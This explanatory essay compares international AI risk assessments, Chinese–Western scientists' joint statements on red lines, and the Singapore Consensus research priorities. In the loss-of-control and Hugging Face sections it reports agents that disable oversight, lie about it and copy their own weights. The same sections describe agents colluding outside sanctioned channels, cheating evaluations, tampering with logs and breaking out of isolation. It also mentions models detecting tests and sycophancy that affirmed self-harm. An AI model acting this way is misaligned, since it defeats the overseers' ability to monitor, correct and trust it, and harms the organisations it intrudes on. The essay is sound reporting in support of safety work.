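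Experts disagree about whether AI help with those tasks would enable a novice to make a weapon. Some argue that novices would still fail to get the equipment and materials or to carry out complex procedures. Others point out that models now supply some of the practical know-how that people used to gain only in a laboratory. The question is hard to settle by experiment because a realistic study could break national security law or international treaties, and developers or governments may keep the results secret. The extra safeguards that several companies adopted in 2025 are therefore precautions and don't prove that the models are dangerous. They also cover only part of the field. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

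### Malfunction and loss of control

AI systems also cause harm when no attack is involved. They invent legal precedents, write faulty code and misread medical questions. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Bengio and colleagues found that such errors had become less common by the end of 2025, but that no combination of known methods made systems reliable enough for critical uses. The UN panel shows that the problem can be much worse outside the main languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation told patients that they had received intravenous "insecticides" when the word should have been "antibiotics".

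A person may have no chance to catch an AI agent's error before it does damage. When several agents work together, one can pass its mistake to the next, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. The February assessment stressed that there was little evidence of this from systems in actual use.

Loss of control is the subject on which experts are furthest apart. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think that this could end in human extinction. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring it would notice and stop dangerous behaviour. The authors give no probability. They divide the problem into three conditions, all of which would have to hold:

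- AI systems can undermine human control.
- They tend to use that ability.
- People deploy them where they have the opportunity.

Laboratory experiments provide evidence on the first condition. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one experiment, a model copied to a new server what it had been led to believe were its own code and parameters. These results show that the behaviour is possible, but they are weak evidence that it would occur without such pressing instructions.

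The second condition, a harmful tendency, can arise without malice. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned the wrong goal from training that looked successful. Experts disagree about whether more capable systems will learn wrong goals more often or only pursue them more effectively.

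The third condition depends on what systems people connect AI to and what they permit it to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has more ways to do harm than a customer service chatbot. However, caution takes time and money, so companies in a race have reason to be less cautious.

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, chiefly because agents could not work alone for long and lost track of what they were doing. The UN panel sounded more worried in July, when it wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It added that cases in which they do are accumulating, and a much larger one followed within two weeks.

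### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days, and they describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks agents can complete, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

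About 1,200 agents, each supposed to work in its own sealed environment, had been communicating through a shared message board that nobody had approved. Around 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating and even tried to tamper with logs.

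Much of this fits what the two assessments had described. Bengio and colleagues warned that models exploit loopholes in tests, and the UN panel wrote that agents might collude and that evaluations of single agents cannot detect such risks. Both treated collusion as a possibility for which there was little evidence, but there is now a good deal of evidence for it.

Two of the February findings no longer hold: that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world, and that agents could not sustain long autonomous operations. The second finding rested mainly on tests of agents working alone. The message board may have helped agents keep going for longer, because an agent that lost track could use what others had already worked out.

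The break-in was not a loss of control in the strict sense, because regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone has reported, extremely costly. The agents needed no goal beyond scoring well on their task to end up in another company's systems. The break-in weakens the argument that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, since the agents had days to coordinate. It also complicates the idea that people decide what an AI system can reach, since OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents and they found a way out.

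Three investigators could not find the cause of the Hugging Face incident in six days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry should establish, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its roots. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months and wants outside investigators to have deep access. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. It is easy to accept that the incident was a major warning shot, but the suggestion that it might be the last is a forecast about future AI systems, which six days of studying past ones cannot confirm.

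### Jobs, mental health and the concentration of power

The remaining risks come more from the wide use of AI than from any single failure. On jobs, the two groups draw on many of the same studies. Bengio and colleagues report that AI could do or assist with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. National studies from Denmark and the United States, published since the first edition, found no effect on total employment. The losses so far fall mainly on people starting their careers. Among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while employment among older workers in exposed occupations has held steady or grown.

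The UN panel compares this decline with the Danish result and concludes that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the American figure covers only young workers in certain occupations. The study of total employment in the United States found the same result as the Danish study.

Forecasts differ more than the evidence on the present does. The lowest estimate the panel cites is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while wages fall sharply. A large survey of economists, AI researchers and skilled forecasters explains part of the gap. Respondents disagreed much more about how labour markets would absorb AI than about how far it would advance, so better evaluations of AI would not settle the argument.

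The two groups differ in how much they conclude about mental health. OpenAI's data suggest that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. That was about 490,000 people when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and the number of users has grown a great deal since. People in distress may use chatbots more, so these figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the crises. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, though chatbots may amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. Chatbots designed for therapy have produced small to moderate improvements in depression.

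The UN panel goes further and identifies sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users whatever the facts, as a systemic risk with documented consequences, including deaths. It describes a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot that did not direct him to help. The panel is right to treat such cases as urgent. But some of its evidence comes from lawsuits and testimony in which families allege that the chatbot contributed, and its text does not always clearly distinguish what is alleged from what is documented.

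The experimental evidence on learning is better. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results. The design of a system can therefore matter as much as whether people use it.

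Only the UN panel treats the concentration of power as a separate major risk. The February report has no chapter on it, although it discusses inequality and the possibility that a small group could secretly tamper with a powerful model. The UN panel counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Private companies produced 91% of them. At several stages of the AI chip supply chain, a single firm has at least 80% of the market. The panel warns that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. Its figures are solid, but it mostly infers the political consequences from them.

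### Languages, rights and the information people rely on

The UN panel's interest in power is part of a wider difference in emphasis. The panel was asked to assess opportunities as well as risks, and it writes at length about who benefits. For example, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness, but the screening saved people's sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. The panel defines the "AI divide" as a lack of influence as well as access. 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

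The panel attaches similar weight to language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and AI developers serve a small fraction of them, although over 1,000 already have the digital and social foundations they would need. Bengio and colleagues treat this mainly as a limit on what models can do, citing a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. The UN panel also treats it as a matter of discrimination. Both concerns apply to safety, because models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and safeguards tested only in English remain untested for most of the world.

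The panel also applies human rights law directly, especially the rights to privacy and non-discrimination and the rights of children. The February report narrowed its scope and left most of these issues to others. A government concerned with surveillance or biased decisions will find much more in the UN text, but the February report is more useful for understanding how an evaluation can go wrong.

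The UN panel and Bengio and colleagues differ in substance on persuasion and public debate. The panel argues that AI is eroding a "shared reality" and refers to elections "heavily influenced" by deepfakes. Bengio and colleagues agree that chatbots can change people's minds in experiments, often at least as well as untrained humans can, but they found little evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory is widespread or more effective than human manipulation. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated. The panel itself concedes that experts dispute AI's role in recent elections. Bengio and colleagues' caution fits the evidence better, at least for now.

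### What neither group can conclude

The UN panel names several areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Researchers do not know whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to growth for whole economies, or how AI will affect jobs. They know that AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology, but not how far, or under what conditions this could lead to a deliberate pandemic. There is no standard way to measure AI's full environmental impact or the effects of its supply chain. No one can say how millions of private conversations with chatbots add up to changes in a society.

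The most awkward gap for governments is the lack of evidence on whether their own remedies work. Even a government that accepts every finding about a risk has little to guide its choice of response. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work. For some, the only measures are of inputs. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025, but there is limited evidence that such voluntary measures work over the long term.

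The February report also leaves open how fast AI will advance. It describes four paths to 2030, developed with the OECD, that range from a halt in progress to systems that match or surpass people at all cognitive tasks, and it calls all four plausible. In a pilot study, AI forecasting specialists gave a 20% chance that six years of progress would soon be compressed into two, and skilled general forecasters gave an 8% chance. Recent progress has already narrowed the range a little. In the slowest scenario, AI systems in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours, but are unreliable and need substantial human support. Leading models now often finish software tasks that take people a day or more, so even if progress stopped now, it would stop at a higher level than the scenario assumed.

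The UN panel's list of evidence gaps omits loss of control. The list gives only examples, but the omission is strange because experts disagree so widely about how likely loss of control is. The panel explains why current oversight is inadequate and why the risk grows as agents gain autonomy. It does not mention the disagreement, present the case of the experts who think such scenarios implausible, or say what evidence would change either side's mind.

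## Joint statements by scientists from China and the West

Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel may recommend policy, so since 2023 some of the best-known researchers in China and the West have signed joint statements telling governments what they should do. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, who leads both the report and the panel. The most detailed statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of closed meetings that has produced five texts. The others are open letters.

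### From a closed meeting to a public text

IDAIS is an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue, meaning that participants do not speak for their governments. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

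The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs the series. The forum began inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, as IDAIS states on its website.

The meetings last two to four days. Participants first discuss technical and political questions, which in Venice included early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes and verification. They then turn these discussions into a statement and sign it. At several meetings, they have also presented the statement to officials or company executives afterwards. The organisers publish the text in English and Chinese. They do not explain on the website how they choose their guests or who writes the first draft.

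Signing a joint statement shows clearer agreement than attending a meeting. After a closed workshop in Singapore in December 2024, the co-host Concordia AI published a summary that attributed no views to individual participants and warned readers not to treat it as endorsed by them. An IDAIS signatory, by contrast, endorses the whole text by name, usually with a job title. The signature creates no legal duty and does not bind the signatory's employer, which matters because some signatories hold official or semi-official posts. Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's digital regulator signed in Venice, and Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which advises on AI policy and standards, signed in Shanghai.

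### Oxford and the Beijing red lines

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The organisers released the statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, includes the full statement and its 19 signatories.

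The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies and derivatives, and to monitor large data centres. Frontier developers would have to undergo independent audits and share their risk assessments with the authorities. Governments should also define red lines, and any system that crossed one would have to be shut down at once, along with every copy. Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

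The Oxford text left the red lines blank. The second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, filled them in. About two dozen people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines, which the signatories called a non-exhaustive list:

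1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
2. No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
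4. No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
5. No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross one of the other four lines.

The first, fourth and fifth lines concern what a system is able to do, so a model could cross them while behaving well. The signatories did not define "unduly", "substantially" or "serious", so the lines are open to interpretation. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 resembles what the fourth line describes, but whether the agents crossed it depends on what counts as harm equivalent to a serious financial loss.

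The signatories placed the burden of proof on developers, who must show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This is much stricter than current practice. Under the Beijing rule, the developers that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 would also have had to show that the safeguards worked.

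To enforce the lines, each country would register its most advanced models and large training runs, and adopt rules that meet a global standard. An international audit would check those rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The signatories also repeated the demand for a third of research budgets.

On the second day, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and to executives including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* says the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who took part, described "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the meeting's success, and unnamed officials can express polite enthusiasm without committing to anything.

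### The Venice proposals

Just over 30 people signed the statement of the third dialogue, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. They included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) has three parts and is mostly about how governments could make red lines work.

The first is emergency preparedness. A new international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that each country adopted at least model registration, disclosure by developers, and tripwires, which are agreed warning signs that trigger a response. Experts and authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Over time the body could set standards and check whether countries met them, again with market access as the incentive.

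Under the second part, the safety assurance framework, experts set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing, but if a model exceeds them, its developer must submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors get access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and a state could forbid further training or release until outside experts approve the case. Monitoring continues after release, with automatic checks that shut a model down if someone runs it outside the conditions the safety case assumed.

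A frontier agent probably could not pass this test today, because a high-confidence safety case would need something close to the scientific guarantees that the UN panel found lacking for agents. The framework therefore amounts to a conditional ban on the most capable systems until the science improves. Some signatories may well have wanted that, but the text presents it as normal engineering practice.

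The third part is research on verification, so that states can check a developer's claims, and eventually each other's, without seeing commercial or military secrets. Possible methods include outside audits, tamper-resistant software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. This may be the most useful of the proposals, since rivals have little reason to sign an agreement they cannot check.

The published versions of the text differ on how much funding this research should receive. Gardels (2024), a co-founder of the institute that hosted the meeting, printed the recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In that version, funding should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. The version in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, gives the share only as "a significant fraction". It is not clear which wording came first.

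Futurism complained that the Venice statement was detailed about remedies but vague about the risks and how they might arise. The criticism is fair if the statement is read on its own, since it takes the dangers as given and refers to the earlier Beijing statement for the red lines.

### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai dialogue of 22 to 25 July 2025 was about deception. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists its 32 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and Yao. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI, also signed, as did a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. The signatories asked developers for safety assurance, with testing before release and monitoring afterwards. They also called for verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards, and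 for research on systems that are safe by design.

Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, notes in its *Special Edition* (2025) that much of it repeated earlier statements. The new claim was that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, whereas earlier signatories had placed the danger largely in the future. "Propensity" was a strong word in July 2025, when much of the evidence came from experiments in which researchers had pushed models hard towards a goal, but it looks more apt since the Hugging Face break-in.

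The fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, shifted the focus from AI systems that escape control to people who use AI for attacks. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the joint statement in both languages. The four founders of the series were again among the signatories. The signatories forecast that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously held only by states, and said that some damage was now likely.

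On cyberattacks, the signatories asked governments to strengthen critical infrastructure and build their own capacity to test models. They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, and to set these thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Trusted defenders would get early access to new models so that they could repair flaws first. On biology, the signatories wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, access to the most dangerous capabilities only for vetted users, and the removal of hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models.

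The London text says that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. It sets no red lines and no share of research budgets, and most of its requests resemble what governments already do for other hazards. That should make it easier to accept. Yao and Zhang signed it even though one request would be a particular burden for China. The signatories considered delays especially important for open-weight models, where Chinese developers are strongest.

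### Open letters

With an open letter, by contrast, the organisers write the text before collecting names, so a signatory can only accept the wording or decline to sign. To attract many signatories, the text usually has to be short, broad or both.

The shortest joint statement is the Center for AI Safety's single sentence of May 2023. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed it, and had already signed that year's call to pause giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

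In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who has since become Bengio's co-chair on the UN panel, presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It calls for red lines by a set deadline but does not define them, giving only examples of what governments might prohibit, such as self-replicating AI systems and the use of AI in nuclear warfare. A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

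Two letters in 2026 addressed computer security. In one, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) was academics' response in October to several cases in which AI models had broken out of test environments. It called for developers to keep models with hacking skills disconnected from the internet by default.

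| Letter | Signatures | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | more than 350 at launch | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | more than 200 people and 70 organisations at launch | An international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement |
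| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | more than 800 at launch, later over 100,000 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support |
| AI and cybersecurity letter, October 2026 | 420 | Contain models with hacking skills; create an international body to standardise containment and alignment practices; report failures to it and eventually publish them |

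The October letter proposes an international body that would set out best practices and keep a record of failures, but it gives the body no power to punish anyone. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) made the proposal sound tougher than it is by referring to enforcement in the headline.

### What the signatures show

The dialogues produce more demanding wording than the assessments largely because of who takes part. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio co-wrote, had to represent both sceptics about loss of control and people who fear extinction. At a dialogue with a few dozen invited guests, Bengio could sign a statement calling for a third of research budgets to go to safety. A sceptic could presumably attend a dialogue and decline to sign, but the organisers do not publish who was invited or who refused.

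The groups of signatories also overlap, so the first four statements count for much less than four independent findings. On the organisers' lists, seven people signed all four: the four founders, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, and the heads of the Safe AI Forum and FAR.AI, the two organisations that have run the series. AI developers are thinly represented. Zhipu, ByteDance, Stepfun and Anthropic each had at least one employee or founder among the signatories, but nobody listed an affiliation with OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

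Open letters have more signatories but the same basic flaw, since nobody knows how many people saw the text and disagreed. A list of supporters therefore cannot establish a consensus, though Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said the red lines call represents "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM. Surveys are a better way to find out what researchers think because they at least have a known sample.

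Senior scientists in China and the West have signed detailed joint texts on extreme AI risks five times in under three years, and in Beijing they agreed on specific limits on AI self-replication, deception and help with weapons. Their signatures are evidence against the claim that Chinese scientists regard extreme AI risk as a Western preoccupation.

### Objections to the statements

Many critics of such statements think they focus on the wrong harms. Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* describes a meeting at which many participants, particularly from the global South, said that safety is first about the biased outputs, discriminatory systems and misinformation that people already face. Some feared that too much attention to frontier risks would lead others to overlook these harms. They were talking about the safety debate in general, but their objection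 also applies to the Beijing red lines, none of which mentions discrimination or surveillance.

The organisers do not seem to have answered this directly. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* describes their aim as coordination that "minimizes extreme AI risks", so the narrow focus is deliberate. The London signatories came closer to a reply when they argued that a catastrophe would also destroy public trust and squander AI's benefits, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. That is a good reason to work on extreme risks, but it does not show that present harms get enough attention.

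At a workshop in Athens in 2025, participants discussed a broader list of red lines in seven areas, including human rights and the safety of children. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) states that the specific lines "do not represent full consensus among participants". The dialogues reached agreement partly by leaving such subjects out.

A different objection comes from China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong accepts that frontier models pose genuine risks but argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy, used to protect selected firms and make export controls look respectable. The objection applies directly to the Beijing and Venice statements, because both would make market access depend on meeting safety standards. If one bloc wrote the standards, it could use them to shut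 out the other's companies. The signatories would have to answer with the international audit and the verification research, neither of which exists on the scale they proposed.

### Where the demands went

Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 and helped prepare several arms control treaties. Pugwash is an encouraging example of what unofficial talks can achieve, but governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, while private companies own most frontier models.

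The influence of these statements is hard to prove because the same people advise governments, run laboratories and sign statements. The clearest sign of it is in China, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework in July 2025. The framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and several other dangers, and an accompanying study tested 18 models against them. The laboratory was a partner in the Shanghai dialogue, two of its researchers had signed the Venice statement, and Concordia's chief executive signed the Shanghai one. But the laboratory's director had proposed red and yellow lines for AI in July 2024, after the Beijing dialogue but before Venice, so some of the ideas may have been his own. The framework is guidance for developers and has no legal force.

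Chinese companies have promised less. By July 2025, 22 of them had signed safety commitments promoted by CAICT. Two CAICT staff members signed the Shanghai statement that same month. The companies agreed to have safety teams, test their models and prevent risks in "frontier fields", a term they do not define.

Some government statements and policies resemble the scientists' proposals, but no link between them has been documented. Two months after the Beijing dialogue, ministers in Seoul named severe risks that overlap with the red lines, but China did not sign their statement. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, which is close to the registration that the Oxford signatories wanted. Negotiators had worked on the act for years and settled its terms only weeks after the Oxford statement. The chair's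 statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai calls for emergency response systems and says that AI must always remain under human control. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American and Chinese officials have discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This is still only a proposal, and it would be a small part of what the Venice signatories called for.

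Carnegie Endowment researchers argue that prominent Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one that ranks below economic growth, by attending Bletchley and signing the extinction statement. This is the best case for political influence by any of the joint statements, even though the extinction statement is the vaguest of them. It is a single sentence with no instructions, but it may have had more effect than the detailed proposals because it changed which concerns officials could take seriously.

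None of these laws, commitments or official statements includes the most demanding proposals, which are to reserve a third of research budgets for safety, tie market access to an international audit, and shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line. Governments have not reached the agreement that the red lines call sought by the end of 2026, and less than four weeks remain. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests that Britain use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and adds that this would need the support of both the United States and China.

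## The Singapore Consensus and the choice of shared research priorities

The first IDAIS signatories wanted a third of AI research budgets spent on safety, but they did not list in detail which research to fund. Singapore has hosted two meetings to draw up such a list, in April 2025 and May 2026. Each led to a text called the Singapore Consensus, which sets out technical research problems in the safety of general-purpose AI. Both texts exclude research on AI policy.

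### How the agenda is made

The first text, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025), began as a draft by a planning committee of eight academics. The committee collected proposals from the International AI Safety Report and from existing research agendas, including those of Britain's AI institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the drafters revised it over several rounds of comments.

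*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) updates that text and came about in much the same way. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the exchange on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new version appeared in July. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates digital services, shared the secretariat with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute.

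The 2026 steering committee kept all eight members of the 2025 committee and added six. It has six members from institutions in North America (up from five), five from China (up from two) and three from Singapore (up from one). They include the four founders of IDAIS, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that American developers set up.

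The contributors are also more varied than those behind the other international texts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had staff at both exchanges. No large Chinese company was on the 2025 list. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group joined in 2026, but DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese makers of open-weight models, are still missing. The International AI Safety Report had no Chinese developers among its reviewers, and nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed the IDAIS statements.

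The 2026 contributors also include staff of government bodies, among them the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office, India's technology ministry and the Chinese policy and standards academy CAICT. Nobody on either list names a US federal agency as an employer.

### The four areas of research

Risk assessment is the first area, because developers and regulators rely on it when they decide whether a model is fit for release. One open problem is how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, evaluated a version of Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Its outputs mentioned so often that it was possibly under evaluation that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched Anthropic's intentions. Researchers could try to remove the cues that reveal a test.

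Another problem is estimating the worst a model could do, since the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests missed how far its GPT-4o model would go to please people, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Researchers can sometimes detect such harm from public data. In one study, posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT showed a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence almost six months before the mainstream press reported on it.

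The second area, building trustworthy systems, covers how developers specify what a system should do, build it and check the result. Open-weight models present one of the hardest problems because anyone can retrain them to remove their safeguards. Developers can make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers instead filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data. This made the model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after training did. Researchers do not yet know which other abilities they can limit in this way, or how to filter text accurately in hundreds of languages.

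A longer-term goal is to quantify safety. Engineers can do this for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but no existing method gives a strong guarantee about how a frontier model will behave. Groups of agents are also difficult, because their interactions can cause failures that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. For example, a self-driving car that copes well with human drivers may still fail among other self-driving cars.

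Control, the third area, means monitoring a system while it runs and intervening when it misbehaves. Nearly all frontier systems have some monitoring, but monitors make mistakes and determined users can evade them. Developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so researchers need ways to tell whether the supervisor is reliable. Casper and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", or justifying research as safety work when it brings no net gain in safety. For example, a company might cite better oversight methods as a reason to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

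The fourth area, societal resilience, aims to limit the damage when prevention fails. Researchers need faster ways to repair software flaws, better screening of synthetic DNA orders, and ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. They also lack basic measures of how far AI companies have automated their own research. Casper and colleagues suggest tracking three things that outsiders currently have little way of knowing: how researchers divide their work with AI, how often AI systems subvert instructions, and whether automated safety work keeps pace with automated work on capabilities.

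### What changed in 2026

In 2025 resilience was a single paragraph at the end of the control area. Casper and colleagues gave it its own area because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Open-weight models are a large part of the reason. They trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, depending on the ability. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, an open-weight model without effective safeguards may have it within a year, which leaves little time to prepare.

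The change is partly rearrangement. Research on tracking AI systems and labelling AI-generated content moved from the control area in 2025 to resilience in 2026. But the 2026 text also has much more on the infrastructure that agents need, such as identity systems and shared rules for communication.

The warnings have become more urgent. Casper and colleagues write that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years", and they want better tests of dangerous abilities within months. They have also added a note for policymakers that sorts the research into seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, child safety and mental health.

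The 2025 text had a paragraph on how to stop outsiders from copying a closed model by training another model on its outputs. The 2026 text omits this paragraph without explanation. Companies whose models get copied and companies that do the copying have opposite interests, so the subject would be difficult to discuss at a meeting that both attend.

Tegmark and colleagues also stated that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. The 2026 text no longer includes this statement. Casper and colleagues concede that assessing this risk is more prediction than empirical science, but they don't say how far apart the experts are. The UN panel's preliminary report, published the same month, also omits this.

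### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 text has a companion report on agents, which draws on information from leading developers, academic research and government frameworks in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. The report goes beyond research priorities to cover how companies should manage risks now. Its ten principles follow an agent from design to daily use. The right-hand column below gives the ordinary meaning of each term.

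| Stage | Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | The agent has only the access its task requires |
| | Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and for whom |
| | Auditability | Records show afterwards what the agent did |
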